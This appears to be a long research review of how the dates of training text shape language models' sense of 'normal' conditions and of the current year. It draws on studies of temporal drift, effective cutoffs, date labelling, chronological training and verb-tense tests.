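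Researchers can look further back, but often don't. Undark's *Looking More Deeply Into the Past to Gauge the Planet's Future* cites a 2010 study in which only 15 per cent of assessments of long-term population decline used data more than a century old. Even a century of data would be too little for the hawksbill turtle, because by 1800 people had already hunted it to a small fraction of its former numbers in some places.

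Writing about global temperature generally uses an earlier baseline, 1850–1900. According to Ballinger (2026), the late nineteenth century came to represent the "pre-industrial" period because temperature datasets and model simulations start then. Morice, Berry and colleagues, in *An observational record of global gridded near-surface air temperature change*, have now extended the record back to 1781. But as the journalist Chris Mooney points out, people had been releasing carbon for thousands of years before that by clearing forests for farmland.

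In climate science, "normal" can also mean the average over a recent thirty-year period, which weather services move forward every decade. A chart of global warming from the UN climate panel (IPCC) marks both 1850–1900 and a "climate normal" period of 1981–2010. A forecast of "two degrees above normal" therefore uses a warmer baseline than an article about warming since pre-industrial times.

If a model reproduced scientific writing faithfully, its baselines would vary by subject, reaching back to about 1850 for global temperature but often only to 1970 for wildlife. Training on more such papers wouldn't correct this, because they would repeat the same starting dates.

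### Old conditions in recent writing

In the fishery example, each passage about today gives only today's catch, but many real passages also compare it with the past. If a fifth of the present-day passages said "ten tonnes, down from a hundred in 1900", a model that matched its corpus would mention the decline in 18 per cent of its answers to an undated question. That is nine times as often as it would give the 1900 figure in the original example. The model would then learn the old level from recent text, along with how the present differs from it.

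Some recent text describes conditions from centuries ago. Undark describes a 2019 paper that covers conditions as far back as 1497. For that paper, the ecologist Sophie Monsarrat used letters, journals, diaries and books from five centuries of South Africa's colonial history to reconstruct where twelve species of large mammal once lived. Leaving out these records made the animals' historical ranges look smaller than they were.

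Old sources can also enter a corpus directly when researchers put them online. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (Haider, Perschl and Rehbein, 2025) uses an 1845 survey in which the Bavarian finance ministry asked 119 forestry offices how common 44 vertebrate species were in their districts. The foresters replied in their own words. One described whole swarms of ducks covering the river Isar, and another wrote that the wolf no longer occurred. The transcribed replies, now free to download, give a much earlier baseline than most modern wildlife data, which Haider and colleagues say rarely predate 1970. But the entry about wolves shows that losses had begun before 1845.

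The wording of a question can prompt a model to draw on these comparisons. Scientists who call a stock "recovered" or "healthy" are often comparing it with an earlier level. In the invented fishery, if "healthy" were fifty times as common in passages about 1900 as in the rest, it would work almost like a date and make 100 tonnes the most likely answer. If people mostly used "healthy" for a stock that had held steady at its present level, the word would make 10 tonnes more likely. Nobody seems to have measured how such words are used in training text across periods, so the argument from histories is plausible but unquantified.

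### Why the ordinary goes unreported

People write about what they find worth mentioning, so how often something appears in text can differ widely from how often it occurs in the world. Language researchers call this reporting bias. Few people write that a banana is yellow or that the harbour had its usual number of boats. Moore and colleagues measured this tendency directly when they found that unusual temperatures draw more tweets than typical ones.

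A model won't necessarily take the most common present-day condition as normal, because people may mention that condition least. Suppose a fishery lands 10 tonnes in 95 years out of 100 and 60 tonnes in the other five, and writers mention an exceptional year twenty times as often as an ordinary one. Ordinary years then get 95 mentions for every 100 mentions of exceptional years, so a model that matched those frequencies would answer 60 tonnes slightly more often than 10. Its idea of a typical catch would be wrong because writers mention exceptional years disproportionately often, not because the text was recent.

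Reporting bias should help a model learn about sudden changes. When a fishery collapses in a single season, people lose their jobs, and many articles state both the earlier catch and the new one. A slow decline may go unreported because writers judge what is unusual against their own baseline. If that baseline moves every five years or so, as it did for people tweeting about the weather, a change of one or two per cent a year may never seem remarkable to those living through it. Historians and scientists would have to make the comparison later, often from records that start late. So people are least likely to write about the changes that are most likely to shift their baselines.

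### What post-training changes

The argument so far concerns a model that imitates its corpus, but most people use models that have also had post-training. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how post-training affects models' predictions of human behaviour. They compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, which had only pretraining, and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, and in repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history of play, then recorded the probability it assigned to choices such as "accept" and "reject".

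The base model's probabilities correlated better with the human choices than the post-trained model's did in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both models received the same prompt, the base model still had the better correlation about five times as often, so the result did not depend on the prompt format. In games with several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and the base models predicted this behavior better.

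The result reversed for simpler decisions. Post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14 on single-round games, and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. In the single-round games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Human choices in those games were also fairly close to it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes a model more normative and less descriptive, meaning that its predictions move toward what people approve of or ought to do and away from what they actually do. They argue that post-trained models keep the underlying knowledge, since a general loss of ability would have made them worse at everything.

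Because "normal" can mean either what is common or what ought to be, this shift could change how a model answers questions about baselines. A base model asked about a normal catch might continue with the most common figure in similar passages. A post-trained model might lean toward the catch a well-managed fishery ought to have, and so mention the earlier level. But this extends the finding well beyond its evidence, which comes from games and lotteries played by models with publicly available weights and doesn't cover past conditions.

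Theory allows post-training to move the answer in either direction. Shapira and colleagues give the standard formula for a model that maximises a reward while staying close to its earlier behaviour:

p_after(answer) ∝ p_before(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β).

Here r is the reward, which usually comes from ratings of answers, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. In the fishery example, the model starts with a probability of 90 per cent for the current figure, 10 tonnes, and 2 per cent for 100 tonnes. If raters prefer the 100-tonne answer by 4β, its probability rises to 53 per cent and it becomes the most likely answer. If they instead prefer the 10-tonne answer by 2β, its probability rises to 98.5 per cent.

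The outcome therefore depends on which answers raters reward. Many would probably like an answer that explains the decline. Others might prefer a short, current figure, and a rater with a short baseline might mark 100 tonnes as a mistake. Developers could give raters instructions about this, but a general instruction to be accurate would not settle which figure to prefer, since both are accurate for some year.

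Post-training may also narrow the range of answers, regardless of what the raters believe about fish. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that generative models over-produce the dominant patterns in their training data, and that post-training reduces variety further. An earlier baseline described in 2 per cent of the relevant text could then appear in far fewer than 2 per cent of answers. This is a position paper, and its experiment concerns gender in love stories about nurses, so it only weakly supports a claim about historical conditions.

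### Predictions that differ

On either view, a model can answer correctly once the user names a year, so a correct answer about 1900 shows only that the model has the knowledge. The disagreement is about undated questions and what would change the answers to them.

| Observation | If recent text sets the default | If other influences outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to an undated question | The current level, usually without a trend | The current level beside an earlier one, or a question about which period the user means |
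| Effect of a larger share of old text in training | Undated answers move toward earlier conditions | Little change once the model has learned the facts |
| Base model and its post-trained version | Both give the recent level | The post-trained version mentions earlier levels more or less often, depending on the ratings |
| Sudden collapses and slow declines of the same size | Undated answers omit both about equally | Answers mention the collapses more often |

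Questions about a "healthy" level should be especially informative, because different kinds of text would lead to different numbers. Suppose scientists began monitoring the invented fishery in 1970, when it landed 40 tonnes. A model that drew mainly on everyday writing would give 10 tonnes as the healthy level, while one that drew on scientific trend reports would give 40. Only a model that relied substantially on histories and old records would give 100.

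## Experiments that train models on text from different years

Researchers can test whether the age of training text matters by training similar models on text from different years and comparing them on the same material. Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text from a given year or how many questions about that year it answers correctly. Both measures help show whether a model is missing knowledge of a period, but they are less informative about which period it describes when a question gives no date.

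Researchers usually run these experiments to help keep models up to date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a corpus of Polish writing from before 1918, observes that this literature treats the gap between training and use as a defect to minimise. Most studies therefore measure how badly an old model performs on new text. The reverse case, a recent model tested on older text, matters more for baselines, but researchers often report it only as a by-product.

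### How prediction worsens with distance

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained pairs of models with 287 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The older model in each pair was trained only on text published up to the end of September 2017. The control model was trained on the same amount of text, but some of it came from 2018 and 2019. Both models then predicted the text of unseen articles from those two years.

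The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Text | Control model | Older model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2007–2019 | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection, 1969–2019 | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts, 1986–2019 | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap tended to widen in all three collections as the test articles got further from 2017. It was widest in the larger news collection, where 35 per cent of the control model's text came from the test years, compared with 6 per cent in the smaller one. The share of training text from a period therefore seems to affect how well a model predicts that period.

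The older model's predictions worsened faster for numbers and the names of people and places than for other words. They also worsened faster for articles on politics and sport than for articles on lifestyle. For 287 words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", the older model's perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article and 76 the second time, if the model could still refer back to the first mention.

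Text in the prompt can thus make up for much missing knowledge. In another test, Lazaridou and colleagues asked questions about 2009 news articles included in the prompt. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 scored exactly the same as one trained on text up to the end of 2009. This result is mildly encouraging for using models to read old logbooks, but the gap was only a year. Copying an unfamiliar name from an article is also easier than accepting a logbook's record of a catch thirty times larger than expected.

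Training only on older text lowers scores on some tasks but not others. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) fine-tuned ten models on tweets (trained them further on examples of a particular task). They compared models fine-tuned only on earlier tweets with models whose examples included some from the test period. Without the later examples, scores fell by 4.5 points for detecting hate speech and 2.4 for recognising names, but by only 0.8 for identifying topics, and not at all for judging whether a tweet was positive. Ushio and Camacho-Collados attribute the difference to names and events. Tests like these may easily miss a slow decline in a fishery, because it introduces few names or events and people go on using the same words, such as "boats", "catch" and "tonnes", with smaller figures.

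### Whether fine-tuning corrects a mismatch

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) pretrained four models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on five tasks involving news, tweets or scientific papers, using one year's examples at a time, and tested it on examples from every year. This let them separate the effect of old pretraining text from that of old fine-tuning examples.

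A one-year mismatch between fine-tuning and test data lowered performance by 2.84 points on average, while a one-year mismatch between pretraining and test data lowered it by 0.41. The pretraining effect remained even when the fine-tuning data came from the same year as the test data. At 0.41 points per year, a ten-year mismatch in pretraining would lower performance by about four points.

The mismatch also hurt the newest model, pretrained on text up to 2022, which did worse than earlier models on tests from the years of Barack Obama's presidency. Longpre and colleagues warn that newer data can add a "presentist" bias to tasks about the past. They suggest this could happen because a smaller share of the newer corpus comes from the relevant years, or because the facts stated in later pages have changed. The experiment can't distinguish the first cause, which would be a case of missing knowledge,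 from the second, which is closer to treating the present as the default.

The tweet study found that pretraining on text from the test period didn't make up for old fine-tuning examples. For recognising names, fine-tuning on test-period tweets improved scores by 3.5 per cent in models whose pretraining covered that period and by 3.8 per cent in the others. This is compatible with the finding that fine-tuning on the right year doesn't fully make up for old pretraining text.

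This suggests that the dates of a chatbot's post-training examples could matter as well as those of its pretraining text. In OLMo 2's post-training conversations, for instance, the most frequently mentioned year is much later than in its pretraining text. However, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models for narrow tasks, and dates may affect general conversation differently.

The studies disagree about whether larger models are affected more. Longpre and colleagues found that pretraining date had almost no effect on a model with 20 million parameters, whereas Lazaridou and colleagues found that a model 60 per cent larger than their first became outdated at about the same rate. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) also reports similar trends across sizes. All these models are tiny by present standards, so the results are weak evidence about current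 chatbots.

### A separate model for each crawl year

*Temporal Effects* also recommends testing every combination of training and test years, because results vary so much that a single pair can mislead. Thomas and colleagues did this with the three web corpora whose drift they had measured. For each crawl year in each corpus, they trained a new model with 411 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens and tested it on 67 million tokens from every year in the same corpus.

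Some years' text is harder to predict than others', whatever the model. Thomas and colleagues therefore compared each model with the one trained on the test year itself. If L(s,t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t).

Invented figures show why the subtraction matters.

| Training year | Test year | Loss | Loss of the test year's own model | Excess loss |
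|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2022 | 3.10 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| 2022 | 2014 | 3.21 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Excess loss is how much higher a model's loss is on a text than the loss of the model trained on that text's year. The 2022 model has a smaller excess loss on 2014 text than the 2014 model has on 2022 text. Its raw loss is higher in this comparison because the 2014 text is harder for both models. An excess loss of 0.10 corresponds to a perplexity about 10.5 per cent higher.

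In all three corpora, excess loss was lowest when the training and test years were close, and rose smoothly as they moved apart. As in the invented example, models trained on an earlier year had higher excess loss on later text than later models had on earlier text. Thomas and colleagues trained only one model for each year and corpus, but the pattern is so regular that chance is an unlikely explanation. They show the asymmetry in charts and don't summarize it as a single number, so its direction is clearer than its size.

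### Why newer models lose less on older text

Part of the asymmetry follows from how words come and go. Suppose each model gave every word x its true probability in the training year, P_s(x). The excess loss would then be

ΔL(s,t) = Σₓ P_t(x) log[P_t(x) / P_s(x)],

a quantity that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It becomes large when text from the test year often uses words that the model considered almost impossible. If a new name is 10,000 times as common in 2022 as the 2014 model expects, each appearance adds ln 10,000, or about 9.2, to the loss at that word. Old names usually fade more gently, because people go on mentioning them. If a name common in 2014 has fallen to a tenth of its former frequency by 2022, each appearance in the 2014 text costs the newer model only ln 10, or about 2.3.

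Crawling adds to this effect. A crawl from 2022 can include pages written in 2014, so the newer model has probably trained on some older writing, while the older model can't have trained on later writing. Crawling can't be the whole explanation, because Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021, *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*) found the same asymmetry with news articles sorted by publication date.

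Differences in quality between years could also produce an asymmetry. Suppose that a model's loss is the sum of the test year's difficulty d, a term q that is lower when the training year's text is better, and a cost m that depends only on the distance between the years:

L(s,t) = d_t + q_s + m(|t − s|).

If m is zero when the years match, subtracting L(t,t) removes the difficulty of the test year but leaves q_s − q_t. Better text in later crawls would then raise the excess loss of old models on new text and lower that of new models on old text. An m of 0.08 in both directions and a quality difference of 0.02 would give the 0.10 and 0.06 in the table.

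There is some evidence that the quality of training text differs between years. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on crawls up to 2021 and finished its training with text from either 2021 or 2024. The 2024 text raised its score on general tests from 71.7 to 73.2 per cent. However, quality scores hardly changed over the years in two of Thomas and colleagues' three corpora.

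Whatever its causes, the asymmetry means that a recent model's gaps in knowledge of the recent past are a milder problem than an old model's lack of knowledge about what came later. A recent model predicts text from ten years ago less well than a model trained at the time would, but its training data still included most of the vocabulary and many of the events.

This conclusion may not extend to nineteenth-century text. The crawls run from 2013 to 2025 at most, so the largest gap is twelve years, and all the text was online when the crawler collected it. The advantage could disappear over longer gaps, because a fading word may eventually become as rare in recent text as a new word was in old text, and spelling, subjects and kinds of document also change.

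Twelve years is also short compared with many environmental trends. The invented fishery landed 40 tonnes in 1970 and lands 10 today. If the catch fell by the same percentage each year, it was about 13.5 tonnes in 2013. Even a model trained only on that year's reports would learn a figure much closer to today's than to the 100 tonnes of 1900. Comparing the 2013 and 2025 models could therefore show that the age of text matters, even if neither model had learned a figure near the earlier baseline.

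A wrong baseline would barely raise excess loss. Suppose that 1,000 of the 67 million test tokens are figures for normal catches, family sizes or air quality, and that the newer model's loss is 4 higher on each. Its average loss would rise by only 0.00006. A model can therefore predict old text well overall and still be badly wrong about the conditions of the time. Product names and changes in page layout could also raise the loss of a model with a perfectly accurate picture of those conditions.

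The test also gives the model more clues to the date than most users do, since a long passage from 2014 contains many and a question such as "What is a healthy catch?" contains almost none. Loss therefore doesn't show what the model would describe as typical when the prompt doesn't indicate a period.

Developers who optimise for prediction may increase recency skew. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all available years with models trained on only the latest five. The five-year models were usually better at predicting the following year's general web text and medical abstracts, but not scientific papers from arXiv. The researchers suggest that developers could use less text from older years while keeping some of it. This is reasonable for predicting next year's web text, but it would give earlier conditions even less weight in training.

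### Adding dates to the training text

If undated text makes it hard for a model to tell periods apart, one remedy is to label the text with its date. Dhingra and colleagues did this with news articles from 2010 to 2018, sampled evenly across the years. They trained one version of the model T5 on the articles without dates and another with a label such as "year: 2014" before each passage. They also trained nine models, one for each year.

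The test used statements with a missing name, such as the club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2012 or 2019. It scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer.

| Training method | Facts from 2010–2018 | Facts from 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Date labels | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains are modest, but the undated model's errors show which answers it gave by default, since it received no year in training or in the test. For Britain's head of government, it named Theresa May, a later prime minister, when the correct answer, for 2011, was David Cameron. For New York's mayor, it named Michael Bloomberg, an earlier mayor, when the correct answer, for 2016, was Bill de Blasio. According to Dhingra and colleagues, the undated model often gave whichever answer was more common or newsworthy over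 the whole period.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to addressing defaults. The training text had an equal number of articles from every year, and fame seems to have influenced the defaults more than recency did. But these examples come from questions that the undated model got wrong and the labelled one got right, so they don't show how often defaults were too early or too late. In real corpora, recency skew could also make the latest answer the most common one.

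In a separate, more direct test of the effect of older text, Dhingra and colleagues extended the training articles back to 2004. The undated model's score on news from 2004 to 2009 rose by 6.3 points, while its score on 2010 to 2018 fell by 0.8. Adding older writing can therefore restore missing knowledge with only a small drop in performance on later periods, at least over a range of fifteen years.

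Labels give the date an article was written, which limits their use for baselines because the article may describe another time. For example, a 2014 article about fishing in 1914 would be labelled 2014. Only 3.9 per cent of the sentences in the news articles mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, so a model would often have to infer the subject's date from other clues.

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of separate models in *TiMoE*, training one on each two-year slice of text from 2013 to 2024. They combined the models' predictions, leaving out any model whose slice ended after the date of the question. This reduced errors based on later knowledge by up to 15 per cent. The method needs a date for every question, so someone would still have to decide which period the user meant in an undated one.

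### Training in time order

Developers normally shuffle a corpus, so pages from all the crawls appear throughout training. They could instead order the crawls from oldest to newest, but the model might then lose earlier knowledge as training continues on new text. Researchers call this loss forgetting.

*TiC-LM* updated 3-billion-parameter models month by month, training them on each of its web crawls in turn. Models trained only on each new month's crawl became much worse at predicting text from a few years earlier. Mixing in older text, known as replay, largely prevented this. When half of each month's training text came from earlier months and the learning-rate schedule was suitable, the models nearly matched ones retrained from scratch every two years, and used 2.6 times less computation.

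Replaying old text improved results on mathematics and on the documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library, but worsened them on Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and on PyTorch, a faster-changing library. A developer who tunes the mixture for programming might therefore include too little old text for the model to retain information about past social or environmental conditions.

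Fabre and colleagues used much larger models to test how the order of training data affects factual knowledge. They trained two models with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens each, one on shuffled web crawls and the other on crawls in chronological order. The two models scored about the same on general tests of language and knowledge.

Fabre and colleagues built KairosQA, a set of 7,167 questions whose answers change over time, to compare the models' knowledge of different years. A typical question is who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a particular year. The researchers usually gave the model four possible answers, some of them correct for neighbouring years, and recorded which one it rated most probable.

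The order of the training text changed which period's facts the model answered best. The shuffled model did best on facts from around 2015 and 2020, then fell almost to the level of guessing, about 25 per cent, for 2024. The ordered model did best on facts from near the end of its training data. Its accuracy was 34.1 per cent for 2018, 32.4 for 2020 and 38.6 for 2024.

The ordered model's advantage on 2024 facts may come partly from its data. It trained on crawls from 2018 to 2025, and the shuffled model on crawls from 2020 to 2024. Fabre and colleagues compared them only on facts up to 2024, but people were still writing about that year in 2025. Earlier versions of the ordered model make a fairer comparison. Each was most accurate on the year before its training ended, so the version that stopped in 2024 did best on 2023. The shuffled model's crawls also ended in 2024, but its accuracy was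 already declining on recent facts.

Publicly available Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen models were also less accurate about recent years. Within a family, larger models scored higher overall, but their accuracy fell in much the same way. Fabre and colleagues think that shuffled training favours older facts because those facts appear in many crawls. Ordinary training can therefore leave a model's knowledge several years behind its newest text, even though the corpus as a whole is skewed toward recent decades. A lag from 2024 to 2020 makes little difference to a model's picture of normal conditions if the main decline in those conditions happened before 1970.

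Training in time order reduces this lag but weakens the model's knowledge of older facts. Fabre and colleagues tried to recover that knowledge by using equal parts of 2020 and 2025 text in the last stage of training. This slightly raised scores on multiple-choice questions about older facts but lowered scores for 2021 to 2025. Averaging the parameters of the models saved after each year didn't help.

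The order of training text may also affect how closely a model ties facts to dates. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) points out that shuffling doesn't change the overall training objective, since the average loss over a corpus is the same in any order, but it does change how much knowing the year helps at each stage. In a stretch of text entirely from 2019, a year label adds little because the passages all share it. In shuffled text, passages from different years may name different people for the same post, such as coach or minister, and the label helps the model reconcile them.

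In that paper's tests, models with 110 million parameters trained in time order needed about 40 per cent fewer steps to replace an old fact with a new one. Training in this order makes a model easier to update but puts less pressure on it to keep old and new facts apart by date. Users might therefore find it harder to get the facts for an earlier year by naming that year. However, every KairosQA question names the year, and the model trained in time order still did better than guessing on questions about older years.

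Training on newer text may change a model's broader expectations as well as its knowledge of individual facts. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) gave six existing models further training on dated web text, then tested them on questions from pages published after that text. Five improved, the largest got slightly worse, and the average gain was small, at 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models can't have memorised reports of the events in those later pages, so the gain presumably came from more general knowledge of the period.

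None of this tests whether a model takes recent conditions as typical. Most of the questions in KairosQA concern sports teams, awards and people in office. Fabre and colleagues removed questions about population, which can follow a long trend, because those questions require exact figures. They also tested the models on TAQA, an older set of 9,000 questions, without stating a year. This could have shown which period's answers the models gave by default, but nearly all the scores were between 1.5 and 10 per cent, and the differences were too small to tell.

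## What year a model takes it to be

When a question names no year, a model has to assume one. Researchers can find out that year by checking which dated version of a text the model predicts best, asking about facts that change every few years, looking at its verb tenses, or asking it for the year. These methods can give different answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested two OLMo 2 models, the smaller of which, OLMo2-1B, has training text that ends in December 2023. It best predicts Wikipedia as it stood in October 2018, but its verb tenses imply that the present is 2023. When asked for the year, it gives 2011 on average before post-training and 2023 afterwards.

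### The version it predicts best

The idea of an effective cutoff comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. They collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages as each stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month m, they measured a model's average perplexity p(m) on the openings of the pages, then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

r(m) = (p(m) − p_min) / (p_max − p_min).

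The effective cutoff is the month where r is 0, because the model predicts that month's versions best. The rescaling makes models comparable but hides how much better a model predicts its best month than the others. Cheng and colleagues note that the low point is often broad, so an effective cutoff is better read as a range of dates.

Three models trained on The Pile did best on versions of Wikipedia articles from March 2020, the date of The Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's training text included a copy from March 2023, but the model did best on versions from mid-2019.

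Cheng and colleagues searched the training text for the pages and traced the lag to two causes. First, new crawls contain old pages. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama matched versions from before 2023. Second, the software developers use to delete repeated documents misses copies that differ only slightly, for example in their spacing. The developers of one Falcon model had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites still gave the model an effective cutoff around January 2020.

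The Pile's developers deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times. When the developers of Pythia, one of the three Pile models, trained a version without the repeats, that version had an earlier and less sharp effective cutoff. The number of copies can therefore affect a model's effective cutoff as much as the date of the newest copy does.

By contrast, perplexity on *New York Times* articles sorted by publication date started to rise in early 2020, when the models' crawls ended. This is probably because a newspaper publishes an article once, whereas old versions of an encyclopedia page remain in the training text alongside the current one.

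*LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for the date at which a model's knowledge of events ends. Grok-4 answered accurately about events from early 2021 to late 2024, but for later events its accuracy fell and its refusals rose sharply. The Wikipedia method instead finds the period a model's text resembles most, which can be 2019 even for a model that knows about 2024.

### Which year's facts it gives

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested more directly which year models assume by default. They built TAQA, the question set that Fabre and colleagues later reused, from Wikipedia tables. Each of its 20,148 questions had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and the wording didn't specify a year. They compared a model's answer with the correct one for every year and scored the overlap in words from 0 to 100.

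Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019. Zhao and colleagues then tried to make it default to a chosen year. One method added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five worked examples. Another fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with the chosen year's answers, without mentioning the year. The researchers chose questions that the model already had some chance of getting right.

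| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Match with 2021 answers | Match with 2022 answers | Best match with any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target year | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted with 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2021 answers | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the score for 2022 by 62 per cent, to 27.9, which is still low. The score in the last column, which counts an answer as correct if it was right in any year, hardly changed. Training had therefore mostly changed which of its stored answers the model gave. Fine-tuning on answers from 2010 also raised the score for that year, to as much as 2.8 times its earlier level. After fine-tuning on a given year's answers, the score was highest for 2019, not 2022.

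Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally change the year a model assumes. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a general set of questions and answers that was several years old, its default year moved toward 2017. This suggests that a few thousand examples could also change which period's conditions a model describes as normal. But most of the study's questions are about facts such as who holds a post or title, and none goes back before 2000.

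A model may give an outdated answer because it lacks the newer fact, or because it has both facts and favours the older one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities using 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, including heads of state, company chiefs and sports coaches. They kept only the changes where a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability once the question included a date. In 4.1 to 10.3 per cent of these, depending on the model, the model favoured the older name when the question was undated and the newer name when it was dated.

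A one-line date prefix recovered the newer name in 61 to 81 per cent of those conflicts. This somewhat overstates the prefix's effect, because a case counted as a conflict only if the model had already favoured the newer name when asked a dated question. Hossain and colleagues tested four small base models, and even in those, most of the facts a model could recall showed no conflict. Still, the conflicts have the same structure as the present-as-default fault, except that the model defaults to the older state.

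### Verb tense and the stated year

People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2060 there will", so the verb a model predicts after a year shows whether it treats that year as past. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the words "In [year] there", the phrase whose verbs they had counted in OLMo 2's corpora, and compared the probabilities of the verbs that could follow. The tense-based year is the first year y for which

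P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there").

Across 13 base models, the year estimated by the tense test differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the tense test's average error only slightly, to 0.75 years, partly because the estimate for one model was then off by five years.

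| Model | Training cutoff | Wikipedia version predicted best | Tense-based year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

The tense-based year depends on the pretraining text. In OLMo2-1B, it moved from 2021 to 2023 when training switched to the second, more selective corpus, and the verbs in the two corpora showed a similar shift. The year then changed little during post-training.

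The test may measure something narrower than which year a model takes to be the present. The researchers also tried prompts that named events instead of years, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The OLMo 2 models were still more likely to continue with past-tense verbs, even for events after their cutoff. Their ability to tell what was past seems to have depended on having the year's number in the prompt.

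Van Adrichem and colleagues got different results when they asked for the year outright, using ten prompts such as "Today, the year is". Before post-training, OLMo2-1B's answers varied widely around 2011, and the model gave its answer a probability of only about 6 per cent. After the first stage of post-training, it answered 2023 every time and gave that year a probability of 60 per cent.

To find out why, they repeated this stage with altered example conversations. When they removed every example containing a number greater than or equal to 1000, the model consistently gave 2021. When they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the stated year shifted by almost exactly that amount. Post-training therefore teaches a model to give a single year, and the years in its examples largely determine which one.

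### Attempts to change both

The obvious way to update a model is to put the year in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. One version of OLMo2-1B had been fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt. It stated the target year exactly in 94.6 per cent of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target in only 1.7 per cent and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. For a version without that fine-tuning, the stated year was correct in 50.7 per cent of cases and the implied year in 1.4 per cent.

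Results for other models were less extreme. Qwen3.5-27B and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both stated the target year every time. The tense-based year matched the target in 53.3 per cent of cases for the 27B model and in only 1.1 per cent for the 9B model. Matching a year such as 1900 or 2250 exactly is a strict requirement, so low scores don't rule out smaller shifts toward the target.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model on conversations with altered years, and editing it by calculating a small change to a few of its layers to alter particular associations. They tested eight target years, four of which are in the table below. Each cell gives the stated year, then the tense-based year.

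| Target | Fine-tuning on altered years | Editing aimed at the stated year | Editing aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Editing changed whichever year it targeted and left the other almost unchanged. Fine-tuning changed both for some target years in the near future, but for past targets the tense-based year always stayed at 2020. A likely reason is that the model had learned from many sentences that 1988 and 2017 were over, but had seen very few that showed which tense to use with 2041.

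Tests of the model's internal workings fit this separation. Van Adrichem and colleagues could change the predicted tense by altering a single direction in the numbers that represent the year, but they found no comparable pathway for the stated year that worked across different wordings of the question.

### Why tense is up to date and facts are not

Van Adrichem and colleagues found both the pattern in the tense results and the seemingly contradictory pattern from *Set the Clock* in the same two OLMo 2 models. They asked the models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4 per cent of prompts, a real but older answer for 81 per cent, and a made-up answer for the rest. Yet their tense-based years were 2023 and 2024. After post-training, the models declined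 to answer 54 per cent of the prompts and gave the current answer for 25 per cent.

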